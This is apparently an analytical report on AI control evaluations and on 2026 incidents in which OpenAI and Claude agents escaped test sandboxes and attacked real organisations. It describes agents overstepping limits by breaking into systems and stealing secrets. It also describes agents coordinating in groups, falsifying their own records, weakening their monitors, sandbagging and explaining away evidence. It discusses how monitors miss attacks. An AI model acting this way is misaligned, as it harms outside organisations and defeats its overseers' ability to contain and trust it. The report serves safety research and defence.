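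METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recommended testing monitors on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, or on incidents that people had found. Anthropic had done both by April. When its context monitor reasoned in writing, it caught all of a set of artificial transcripts of dangerous behavior, but only five of seven real transcripts that staff had picked for recklessness or security risk. Five of seven is compatible with a true recall as low as 34 per cent. The difference between the two sets could easily be due to chance, but it is still a reason not to rely on artificial transcripts alone.

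### When the attacker never succeeds

Much the same arithmetic applies to an attacker that fails every time. If its true chance of success in each run is p, it fails in all n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so 3/n is an approximate upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence. An attacker that fails 30 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 10 per cent. After 300 failures the limit is 1 per cent, and after 3,000 it is 0.1 per cent. The approximation is too crude for very small samples. For five runs it gives 60 per cent, but the exact limit is 45 per cent.

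Even a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt is not very low for a company that runs agents thousands of times a day. A model would then have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, though dozens of failures would probably have alerted somebody first.

The runs also have to be independent. Suppose staff run ten side tasks 30 times each, and every run of a given task has the same result. The 300 failures then count as only ten independent observations, and the limit is about 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent, so varying the tasks is more useful than repeating them.

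The bound holds only for the attacker, tasks and safeguards used in the test. It does not apply to next year's model, even after three thousand failures by this year's.

### Results in recent system cards

The clearest published figures for uncaught side tasks come from Minimal-LinuxBench, which Anthropic adapted from a test by Redwood Research. It has 1,948 pairs of ordinary tasks and side tasks in software environments where mistakes would be serious. *Covert Capabilities* gives these rates of uncaught success from a sample of 200, with the attackers' extended reasoning switched off.

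| Attacker | Monitor gives a verdict at once | Monitor reasons in writing first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 11.4% | 2.7% |

A low rate can mean that the monitor is good or that the attacker is bad at the side task. For Mythos Preview, the two can be separated because Anthropic tested its monitors on the 69 runs in which the model had completed the side task. The monitors flagged 70 per cent of these runs without written reasoning and 93 per cent with it, so they missed about 21 and five runs respectively. For those misses to make up 11.4 and 2.7 per cent of the valid runs, there must have been about 184 valid runs. The model therefore completed the side task in about three out of eight runs, and in the rest there was no completed sabotage for the monitors to miss.

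Sonnet 4.6's zero is harder to interpret because the summary doesn't say how many side tasks the model completed. If about 184 of its runs counted too, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1.6 per cent on its uncaught success rate. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview differ by about two runs against the better monitor, which is too few to show which model is harder to catch.

Two months later, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed it, reports an uncaught rate of 0 per cent on the same test with a monitor that used written reasoning, and 9.2 per cent if the model stopped narrating its work. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 ranked Mythos 5.1 among the best models the company had tested at completing side tasks undetected and at controlling what it wrote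 in its reasoning. Anthropic treats these results as "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor. That seems fair, because a test score also depends on the monitor and the tasks. But the results are a reason to retest monitors with each new attacker.

### Whether a model can escape and whether it tries

In a control evaluation the model attacks because staff told it to. A news story that a model "tried to escape" in such a test would be misleading, however well the model did. Anthropic separates the two questions in its April assessment by estimating how likely a model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed:

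chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

The instruction to attack fixes the first factor at 1, so that the test can measure the second.

To estimate the first factor, researchers put a model in a situation where it could do harm, without asking it to. Lynch and colleagues did this in their simulations, and in some of them models covertly changed code or helped users commit fraud. Ordinary capability tests can also reveal such behavior by accident. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its task and affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

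Tests of what a model does unprompted tend to miss rare behavior. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or permission checks to finish a task in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs during internal use. If something happens once in 10,000 runs, a test of 300 runs will miss it 97 per cent of the time.

They also miss behavior that appears only in situations nobody thought to test. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code under particular conditions, and its alignment audit failed to detect the problem, although its audits had succeeded in all earlier exercises of this type. The monitoring did flag the harmful behavior, which is some support for using both audits and monitoring.

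Control evaluations avoid these difficulties by assuming that the model will try to copy its weights. If a developer can show that an attempt succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, the chance of harm from any one opportunity is below 1 per cent, whatever the model's aims are. This is the method's main attraction, but the result is reliable only if the attacker in the test did its best.

### Models that recognise the test

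Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. It matters most for tests of what a model does unprompted, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will still pass them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a measurement from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal states during automated behavioral audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced something it chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

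cheema's complaint is that Anthropic did not estimate how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. Such a measurement is possible on a small scale. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that gave models an opportunity to cheat, telling them that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For Fable 5.1 it went from 57 to 53 per cent, which is hardly a change. peralice calls the work tentative, and it concerns a single task, but it suggests that good behavior in a recognisable test is weaker evidence for the newer model.

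To address the problem of models recognizing tests, developers can make tests more realistic, compare behavior with and without signs of a test, and look at real use. Anthropic relied mainly on real use for Mythos Preview, since people inside the company had been using the model for actual work. Real use is reasonable evidence about common behavior but does not cover rare, extreme situations. METR suggested training a model to tell tests from real use, to find out how well it could do so if it tried. A model might also recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, in which case developers reading the transcripts would underestimate the problem.

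In a control evaluation, the attacker's awareness that it is being tested is less of a problem. The model has already been told to attack, and if it tries its hardest, it doesn't matter whether it believes the weights are real. Its awareness does matter if it uses it to decide when to hold back.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A misaligned model could deliberately fail at the side task so that weak safeguards look strong, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic argued in 2025 that pretending to be less capable would serve few of a model's strategic goals, since a model that seems unreliable gets less work and fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR disagreed, arguing that a model might want to hide its abilities while it waited for a better opportunity, or to mislead researchers about how fast models were improving. METR's argument is even stronger in a control evaluation,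 because a model can do excellent ordinary work and keep researchers' trust while failing at the side task.

There is some evidence that models sandbag, or covertly underperform. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra did so on safety research tasks. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, though a model that sandbagged well would be hard to catch this way.

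Training the attacker on the side task is probably the best defence against it holding back, because rewarding success tends to bring out abilities that a model would otherwise not show. Staff can also compare the attacker's results with its performance on harmless tasks that need the same skills. If a model administers servers expertly in its normal work but can't find a file in the test, the gap is worth investigating. Using several attackers from different developers also helps, since they are less likely to hold back in the same way.

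METR also asked Anthropic for written assurances in 2025, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in a test or reason about how to do so. This covered earlier versions from the same training. Anthropic was also asked to confirm that no training had quietly reduced the relevant abilities. It answered, but METR could not publish the answers. METR interviewed one employee as a check and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Such checks help guard against a company misleading its reviewers, but they can't reveal sandbagging that the company has missed.

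### Weak attackers and tests that are too easy

An attacker can also do badly unintentionally. One February test measured whether Opus 4.6 could deliberately misbehave only very rarely. The model scored poorly, but Anthropic drew no conclusion because it had little confidence in the test and thought it had failed to bring out the model's real ability. In the SHADE-Arena tests, Anthropic let Opus 4.6 reason in a private space that the monitor could not read, and regarded the result as roughly the best the model could do. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR expected that further training could raise the score. Anthropic then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the score but slightly more worried that other experiments contained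 undetected mistakes.

The tester whose best strategy defeated Anthropic's context monitor was a METR employee, and the rest of that exercise shows how much the choice of attacker can matter. The monitor scored 14 out of 15 against attacks written by models. Against the employee's medium-effort strategies, it scored 7.5 out of 10 with written reasoning and 5 without. A developer that had tested only with model-written attacks would have thought the monitor almost perfect. Human attackers are expensive, and this exercise took three weeks, but their attacks give some idea of what a better model might do. Anthropic had not yet tested the whole monitoring process, from first flag to human reader, against transcripts written to evade it.

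A test can also become too easy to be informative, or saturated, which means that scores are so close to the top or bottom that they no longer show further progress. Anthropic's first sabotage tests had this kind of limitation by 2025, when agents could work through longer tasks with many steps. Anthropic introduced SHADE-Arena as a harder replacement. In August 2026 it had a similar problem with capability tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer captured increases in capability.

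In a control evaluation, an uncaught success rate of zero may mean that the safeguards are strong or that the attacker was too weak to test them. Staff can tell which by strengthening the attacker in steps, with more information about the safeguards, then more training and finally human help, until it starts to succeed. If it succeeds after the first step, a slightly better model might too. If it still fails with a skilled person helping it, the safeguards have a margin of safety, and the developer can roughly estimate how much better a model would have to be to get past them.

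## OpenAI's agents outside their test environments in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a specified flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents got onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face and downloaded private data, though nobody had asked them to attack a real company. On 19 July, agents in other runs took over part of OpenAI's own research network.

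METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

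### The boundary that failed

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents sometimes need to install software. OpenAI therefore let them fetch packages from a server on its own network, and that server had internet access. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the server and used it to reach the internet. They also used it to leave messages for each other, although they were supposed to work alone.

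An agent in a training run had already left a note on the server on 12 May, asking for a missing file, and agents had used the server to get online on 26 May. They had administrator rights over it by 26 June, and on 4 July they used it so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which unintentionally erased the messages, and blocked the known route to administrator rights. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were online again just after midnight.

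The same weakness could undermine an egress limit. If a server that holds weights can reach a shared service that has a faster connection to the outside, the limit has to cover that service too.

### From the internet to Hugging Face's servers

Once online, the agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. They combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to gain wider access.

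| Stage | Time (UTC) | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet | 8 July, 00:06 | |
| They find working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, 09:41 | 2 days 10 hours |
| They read secrets from a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 04:38 | 19 hours |
| They run their own commands there | 11 July, 16:07 | 11 hours 29 minutes |
| They have administrator-level access to several groups of servers | 12 July | Under 13 hours |
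| An alarm at OpenAI leads to an investigation | 19 July, 12:03 | About a week |

The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had found a way to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they got each flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

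OpenAI did not stop the attack. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

### How the agents cooperated

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, including over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

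One agent assigned tasks to hundreds of others, which often passed parts of the work on. An agent running out of its computing budget handed its notes to another with the same task and a larger budget. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but could produce information for the rest. The agents agreed on signals for holding or vetoing an action, and began signing messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. They also interfered with each other and ignored requests to pause.

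Objections had little effect on the group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that, in their reasoning, called the attack unethical and then left. Another agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused. When a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated this as permission and continued.

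This kind of cooperation makes a control evaluation with a single attacker less informative. Suppose each agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a way through a barrier. A developer that tested one agent at a time would see about one success in 1,000 runs. If 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70 per cent, and that agent can tell the others through a shared message board. The agents can also specialise, so no single agent has to be good at every step of an escape.

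METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack, which made this a form of untrusted monitoring. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. Some agents had also falsified records of their own actions in small tests, affecting about 7 per cent of the transcripts. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors rely on. This seems to conflict with METR's finding unless those logs are separate from the records METR read.

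### No reported attempt to copy weights

OpenAI's reports, Hugging Face's disclosure and METR's chronology of the attack describe no attempt to copy model weights. The agents copied four private code repositories and some private datasets. The largest download for which OpenAI gives a size was 731 megabytes, less than 0.05% of the size of a two-terabyte model. That file went into OpenAI's network, so a limit on data leaving the network would not have affected it.

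The theft of small secrets is more worrying. On 13 July, agents stole a key that gave them administrator rights over the package server. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain those rights. During that day's intrusion, agents read 956 secrets from the system where OpenAI stores passwords and keys. OpenAI does not say whether any of these would have given access to stored weights. It moved the first research model's weights to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys, possibly only as a precaution.

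Copying weights would probably not have helped the agents with their tasks, so the fact that they did not try is weak evidence about what they would refuse to do. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Detection time and response time

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion into its systems. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals exposed the attack. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know who was responsible. Its staff had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, so the staff ran an open model on their own machines.

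On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved, and it announced this the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

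OpenAI staff had seen earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found unauthorised internet access, but the leaders who dealt with the server's breakdown in July did not realise that the board existed or how significant it was. On 27 June, less than a day after agents became administrators of the server, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents continued for another week, until the server failed.

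The responders correctly identified the source, which may be why they were not more worried. An agent taking a hacking test produces traffic that looks like hacking, so staff can easily treat an alarm as a normal result of the test. A faster alarm would not have helped on 27 June, because the people who received the alarm decided to let the run continue.

On 19 July the alarm went off at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Much of the damage to OpenAI's network happened in those five hours and 34 minutes. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, took control of an underlying machine at 15:59, created an administrator account at 16:48 and solved one of their assigned hacking tasks at 17:34.

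The response also took most of the time in the OpenAI case that Rein describes. Noticing the problem and starting the review accounted for about 11 per cent of the total. That figure depends on Rein's account, because OpenAI's two reports on the July incident do not cover the case.

Such delays are more harmful when a model is exfiltrating itself. At 100 megabits a second, about 250 gigabytes could leave in the time OpenAI took to respond on 19 July. That is twice the size of a two-terabyte model compressed 16-fold. A developer should therefore measure the time from the first harmful action until the agent can no longer act, and set its egress limit accordingly.

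### Other cases OpenAI has published

In another case that OpenAI described in July, an agent had instructions to post its results only on Slack. It found a weakness in its sandbox and posted them on a public code-sharing site instead, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*. The model also tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. OpenAI temporarily stopped employees from using it, then restored limited access with new monitoring. OpenAI concluded that checking individual actions is not enough for models that work for days, because their intentions may be clear only from the whole series.

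In another case, outside researchers revealed about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior.

OpenAI published the first six cases under this framework in mid-September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these four as critical but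 did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). On 20 October, OpenAI described two further cases, in which agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them.

Given the long delays, the published cases may not be a complete list. Agents had also crossed boundaries in other tasks, which suggests that the July incident was unusual mainly in its scale.

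### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's main changes address specific failures in the July incident.

| Failure | Change |
|---|---|
| A shared server gave agents a route to the internet | OpenAI removed the server from this research environment and barred high-risk runs from reaching the internet, even through another service |
| Agents that left a sandbox could reach other systems | Untrusted code must run in virtual machines, with separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider group of servers |
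| No monitor read the agents' reasoning in these tests | Monitors must cover all training by trial and error, and all tests, in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools |
| Staff let suspicious runs continue | For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
| Training sometimes rewarded cheating | OpenAI is expanding rewards for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken |

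OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. The company was also tightening access to model weights, but gave few details.

The 30-minute rule could have prevented the agents from reading the secrets and taking over the machine on the afternoon of 19 July, if responders had paused the runs by 12:33. It might not have helped on 27 June, when staff understood where the activity came from but underestimated it. A rule like this works only if staff don't dismiss an alarm as false simply because it comes from a test.

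OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, so the estimate benefits from hindsight. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluations of its next model, Astra, found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning can reveal about misbehavior. Monitoring of reasoning, one of the company's main fixes, may therefore work less well on the models where it is most needed.

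OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems in this test, though they don't change the agents' abilities. If the number of attackers had fallen in the same proportion, about seven would have remained instead of 700, and a few agents found the flaws that the others used.

### Persistence or something worse

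OpenAI attributes the incident to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their original goals. The timing on 19 July supports this, because the agents kept working on their hacking tasks while they had administrator rights over part of the research network. A model trying to escape would have had better uses for that access. OpenAI also suggested over-persistence as a possible explanation for the monitoring cases in October, though it had no satisfying account of them.

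OpenAI's own findings include evidence for a more worrying interpretation. Some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access because these might be useful to the group. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main research model, and training sometimes rewarded them. The agents on 19 July included instances of a model with different later-stage training, so the problem was not confined to one model. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) argues that AI companies can no longer guarantee containment under current systems, and reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents.

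Both readings can be true. An agent can start collecting access because it needs it for a task, then continue because access is useful for almost anything. OpenAI is probably right about how the incident began, but that is little reassurance about what more capable agents would do after a similar start.

The developer needs safeguards against self-exfiltration that work whether an agent is trying to escape or only trying to get a high score. An agent trying only to get a high score might still copy its weights, for example to keep working after its budget runs out, and that copy would be just as hard to recover. A monitor that looks for plans to escape could miss this, because the agent's reasoning would be about finishing the task. The monitor should flag any unauthorised attempt to reach or move the weights, whatever reason the agent gives.

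A model that wanted to leave might wait for one good opportunity and try to avoid attention. The July agents tried many routes and left a great deal of evidence, so staff had more chances to catch them, but the agents also had more chances to find a flaw. Fear of discovery may restrain a model that is waiting for its opportunity, but it would do little to deter agents that will risk failing their own tasks to help the group. An egress limit does not depend on either kind of agent fearing discovery.

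## Claude models on the live internet, and the repairs that followed

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own test records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Another incident became known in August. In every case, the test environment should have been sealed but had an open internet connection.

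No model tried to copy itself, and the test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, so the incidents provide little evidence about the barriers around the weights. They show how a company can believe for months that a barrier exists when it doesn't, and what models may do during that time.

### Four incidents and an open connection

Irregular, an outside company, built all the tests for Anthropic. Each gave Claude a fictional scenario and a hidden flag to retrieve from a target machine. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

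| Model | What it did to real systems | What it made of signs that they were real | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to a third party's machine and read one person's information | Almost always treated the machine as part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took data from a company's database and, in the most aggressive run, deleted a user's account | Recognised the company as real but assumed that the test covered it | In that run, the company's server stopped responding |
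| Internal research model | Broke into one company's system and downloaded files | Tested whether the internet was real and decided it was a replica | It recognised the name of a real company |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database | Explained the signs away | The session timed out |

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the search began. It had identified three of the incidents by the next day, and it contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest of the three dated from April. The July search missed the January incident involving Opus 4.6, which Anthropic found about seven months after it happened, while assembling transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not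 noticed the intrusions.

Staff would have had to read more than 15,000 randomly chosen transcripts for an even chance of seeing one of the six bad runs.

After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The result is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has not overlooked another large incident, although it relies on Claude to judge the behavior of Claude models.

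### How the models treated the evidence

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude kept referring to real systems as part of a simulation. By 9 September it had changed its view, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now saw two kinds of misalignment: recklessness, and biased reasoning in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. IST similarly describes a model that kept pursuing its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem.

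The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each output from the incident in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said this about only 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 said its target might be real rose from 11 to 88 per cent, but the model still went ahead roughly 45 per cent of the time, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

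Opus 4.7 responded more to whether it had permission. It acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of replays. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

The research model appeared to behave best because it stopped by itself, but it may have done so partly by luck. In July, Anthropic had taken the stop as a hopeful sign about newer models. When Anthropic later replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

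The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to end its task eight times after accidentally making its target unreachable, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. In a later experiment, Anthropic gave the research model a way to abandon an impossible task without penalty. The model always used it within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This easy precaution would probably have prevented at least one of the incidents.

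Biased reasoning could also make self-exfiltration more likely. If it leads a model to conclude that a real company is a simulation, it might also lead the model to conclude that real weights are dummies. That conclusion would be plausible because control evaluations do use dummy weights.

The same reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Without access to the reasoning, it flagged about half. In other tests, reading the reasoning had helped monitors, so a developer may need to run monitors both with and without access to it.

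Anthropic found no single cause but identified one decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and chose the one without some exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries, partly because employees found that version more usable. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they said they believed the environment was fake. They were right, so their rates may overstate how often they would take such actions on real systems.

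### The UK AI Security Institute's case

*Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers a separate case. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so that it could measure what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models.

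| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into an open-source project. The runs were not independent, because an agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Nine runs out of 43 is therefore an unreliable estimate of how often an isolated agent would misbehave.

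The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the 28th, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI discovered its problem in days, while Anthropic took months. The alarm came from general monitoring of outgoing traffic, which supports using such monitoring around weights. However, the anonymity network was an unusual route that made the traffic easy to notice, and the team might have missed data leaving through an ordinary connection.

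AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. A maintainer of the project, for example, had refused the malicious code. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to think it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behavior, since agents also exceeded their scope in runs that gave them the instructions they needed.

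Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the model in simulated versions of the challenge. Mythos 5 often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a developer that excused the behavior would be relying on the model's judgement of whether it was in a simulation, which the model had just shown it could get wrong.

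### Repairs to the test environments

Anthropic said on 31 August that it had added a classifier that checks each test in real time. If a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This provides the live monitoring that most tests lacked. Because nobody has to decide whether to stop the run, it also avoids the kind of delay that let OpenAI's agents continue for hours after an alarm.

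Anthropic reported in September that its blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior in these incidents, as would be expected, since it built them in response to the incidents. The company has installed a similar classifier in its higher-risk training environments, with changes meant to avoid teaching models to evade it. Blocking is easier to apply in tests than in everyday work because ending a test by mistake does little harm.

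Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes, and it has unreleased models try to break out so that staff can fix the weaknesses the models find. This mainly addresses the kind of failure that occurred at OpenAI, where agents exploited an unknown flaw, since Claude had no need to break through anything. When Anthropic searched its recent internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling, but it found various configuration mistakes that models had used. None had led to the compromise of an outside system.

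In Claude's case, nobody had confirmed that the environments were sealed. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to allow only one external connection, to the model itself, and to verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. A misaligned model might not report a weakness it finds, so testers also need a check that does not depend on the model. A short program that tries to reach an outside address could reveal an open connection in seconds.

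The guidance also tells testers to confirm that a challenge is solvable, because agents tend to look elsewhere when it isn't. That check would not have been enough in two of the four incidents. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the early Opus 4.6 disabled its own target, so both tasks became impossible partway through.

Testers should also write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the sandbox is misconfigured and the model can reach the internet. The claim that it has no access would then be false, and a model that believed the claim would have a reason to treat everything it reached as fictional.

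Anthropic's experiments suggest that instructions help, but less so as a run continues. A reminder of the test's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. Some of these runs had more than a thousand actions, so an instruction at the start may have little influence by the end. The guidance therefore also calls for continuous monitoring that ends a run if the model goes outside its scope.

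### Security work that began in April

Three other measures in the August post are more directly relevant to protecting the weights. They came from a company-wide security effort that started in April, and they mostly predate the July incidents. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to those incidents.

Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. If staff overlook one of many new machines, it stays offline until someone opens a connection. The rule complements the egress limit, which applies to allowed connections.

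Anthropic also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Excessive access gives a thief more credentials to steal and could let an agent reach the weights without breaking in. Anthropic does not say how many such accounts remain.

Finally, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy because it had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work. Most had met them by early summer, so the reassignment was largely over before Anthropic discovered the incidents. The extra staff had strengthened Anthropic's main systems, but the open connection was in another organisation's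 system. Anthropic acknowledges that the effort had missed evaluations, particularly those run by outside partners.

### The October disclosure

The August repairs dealt mainly with tests that should have been offline. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described problems on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and reached data that required a token or a fee. It had also got around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and considered them much less severe than the earlier incidents. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

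*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Testers no longer have to trust a model's judgement about which sites it may use, but the tests are less realistic. The change also does not cover everyday internal use, where some of the October cases arose and where agents may need the web to do their jobs. AISI has made a less drastic change. Its hacking tests no longer include internet access by default, and staff must justify each decision to grant it.

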